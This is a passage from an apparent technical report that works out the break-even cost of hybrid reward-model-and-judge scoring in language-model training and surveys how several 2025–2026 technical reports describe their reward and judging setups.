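Here c<sub>cheap</sub>, c<sub>RM</sub> and c<sub>exp</sub> are the costs of one score from the cheap judge, the reward model and the expensive judge. F is the fixed cost of building the hybrid, and N is the number of samples over which the developer spreads that cost. If the expensive judge compares pairs, e* is the number of comparisons per answer. The lowest escalation rate that Xu and colleagues used in training was 6.6% of pairs. With four answers per prompt, there are 1.5 pairs per answer, so that rate means about 0.10 calls to the expensive judge per answer.

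At the HealthBench prices for Gemma and Opus, e* is 0.45 ÷ 133.20, or 0.34%, if the reward model costs nothing to build or run. It is 1.3% if both judges also use the same grading settings. Xu and colleagues' escalation rates were far higher, so a cascade like theirs would cost more than Gemma at these prices. If the reward model costs $160 to train, the developer would have to reuse it in about four runs before the hybrid cost less than Gemma, even if the hybrid never called the expensive judge.

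The result is different when the cheap judge costs more, for example because the task requires long reasoning. Suppose the cheap judge costs $5 per 1,000 samples and the expensive judge costs $20. The reward model costs $0.05 per 1,000 samples to run and $100 to build. Spread over a run of 96,000 samples, the build cost is $1.04 per 1,000, so e* is (5 − 0.05 − 1.04) ÷ 20, or 19.5%. The table shows how this limit changes when prices fall and the reward model's costs stay the same.

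| Change in prices | Cheap judge, per 1,000 | Expensive judge, per 1,000 | Break-even escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $20.00 | 19.5% |
| Only the expensive judge's price halves | $5.00 | $10.00 | 39.1% |
| Only the cheap judge's price halves | $2.50 | $20.00 | 7.0% |
| Both prices halve | $2.50 | $10.00 | 14.1% |
| Both prices fall by three quarters | $1.25 | $5.00 | 3.2% |

Falling prices favor the hybrid only if the expensive judge's price falls faster than the cheap judge's. If both fall at the same rate, the reward model's fixed cost becomes a larger share of the hybrid's total cost, which favors the cheap judge.

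This comparison treats the two designs as equally good. If the hybrid trains a better policy, it is worth its extra cost when

value of the improvement > hybrid cost − cheap-judge cost

In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with Gemma as the judge scored an average of one point (0.010) below those trained with the best judge tested. If a hybrid that escalated 10% of answers to Opus matched that best judge, it would gain about one point over Gemma and cost at least $1,236 more per HealthBench run. If all prices fell tenfold, the extra cost would be about $124, which even a small improvement might justify. But Opus could then grade every answer for about $1,279, the price of escalating 10% of them today, and a developer who could afford that would have less reason to build a router.

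### What developers disclose

Six technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe how developers scored answers in training. None describes a reward model that sends uncertain samples to a judge.

*SearchArt* (2026), on an agent that searches for information, comes closest. A rule-based program first compares each answer with the known solution. A judge decides only when the rules are inconclusive, for example because the answer uses another name for the same person. This is a cascade used during training, but its first stage is a set of rules, as in TinyV, and the method needs a known solution.

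Two of the reports describe distillation. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a smaller judge on examples labeled by a strong model, then using it as the main source of rewards. Scoring one long document against a full rubric with a large model would have taken dozens of calls. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system, describes turning a judge that evaluates answers in several steps into a reward model, because the steps took too much computation during training and the judge's coarse labels gave the policy too little information.

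Others divide the work by a fixed rule. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines a judge's scores with rule-based checks in a ratio of 9 to 1, with the checks available for only part of the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a reward model for general helpfulness and rules or program execution for mathematics and code. Its developers removed mathematics questions from the reward model's stage after finding that including them lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 2%. They route questions by subject, as decided before training starts, and the "cascade" in the name refers to successive stages of training. The developers also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers better, which suggests a developer could spend money on the first scorer instead of a second one.

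The developers of Mellum 2 avoided having to choose a judge by training only on tasks that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this removed the risk of a noisy reward model dominating the updates.

At least one system, Ma and colleagues' customer-service agent, uses selective judging. Others may use cascades without saying so, since developers rarely publish every detail of their training.
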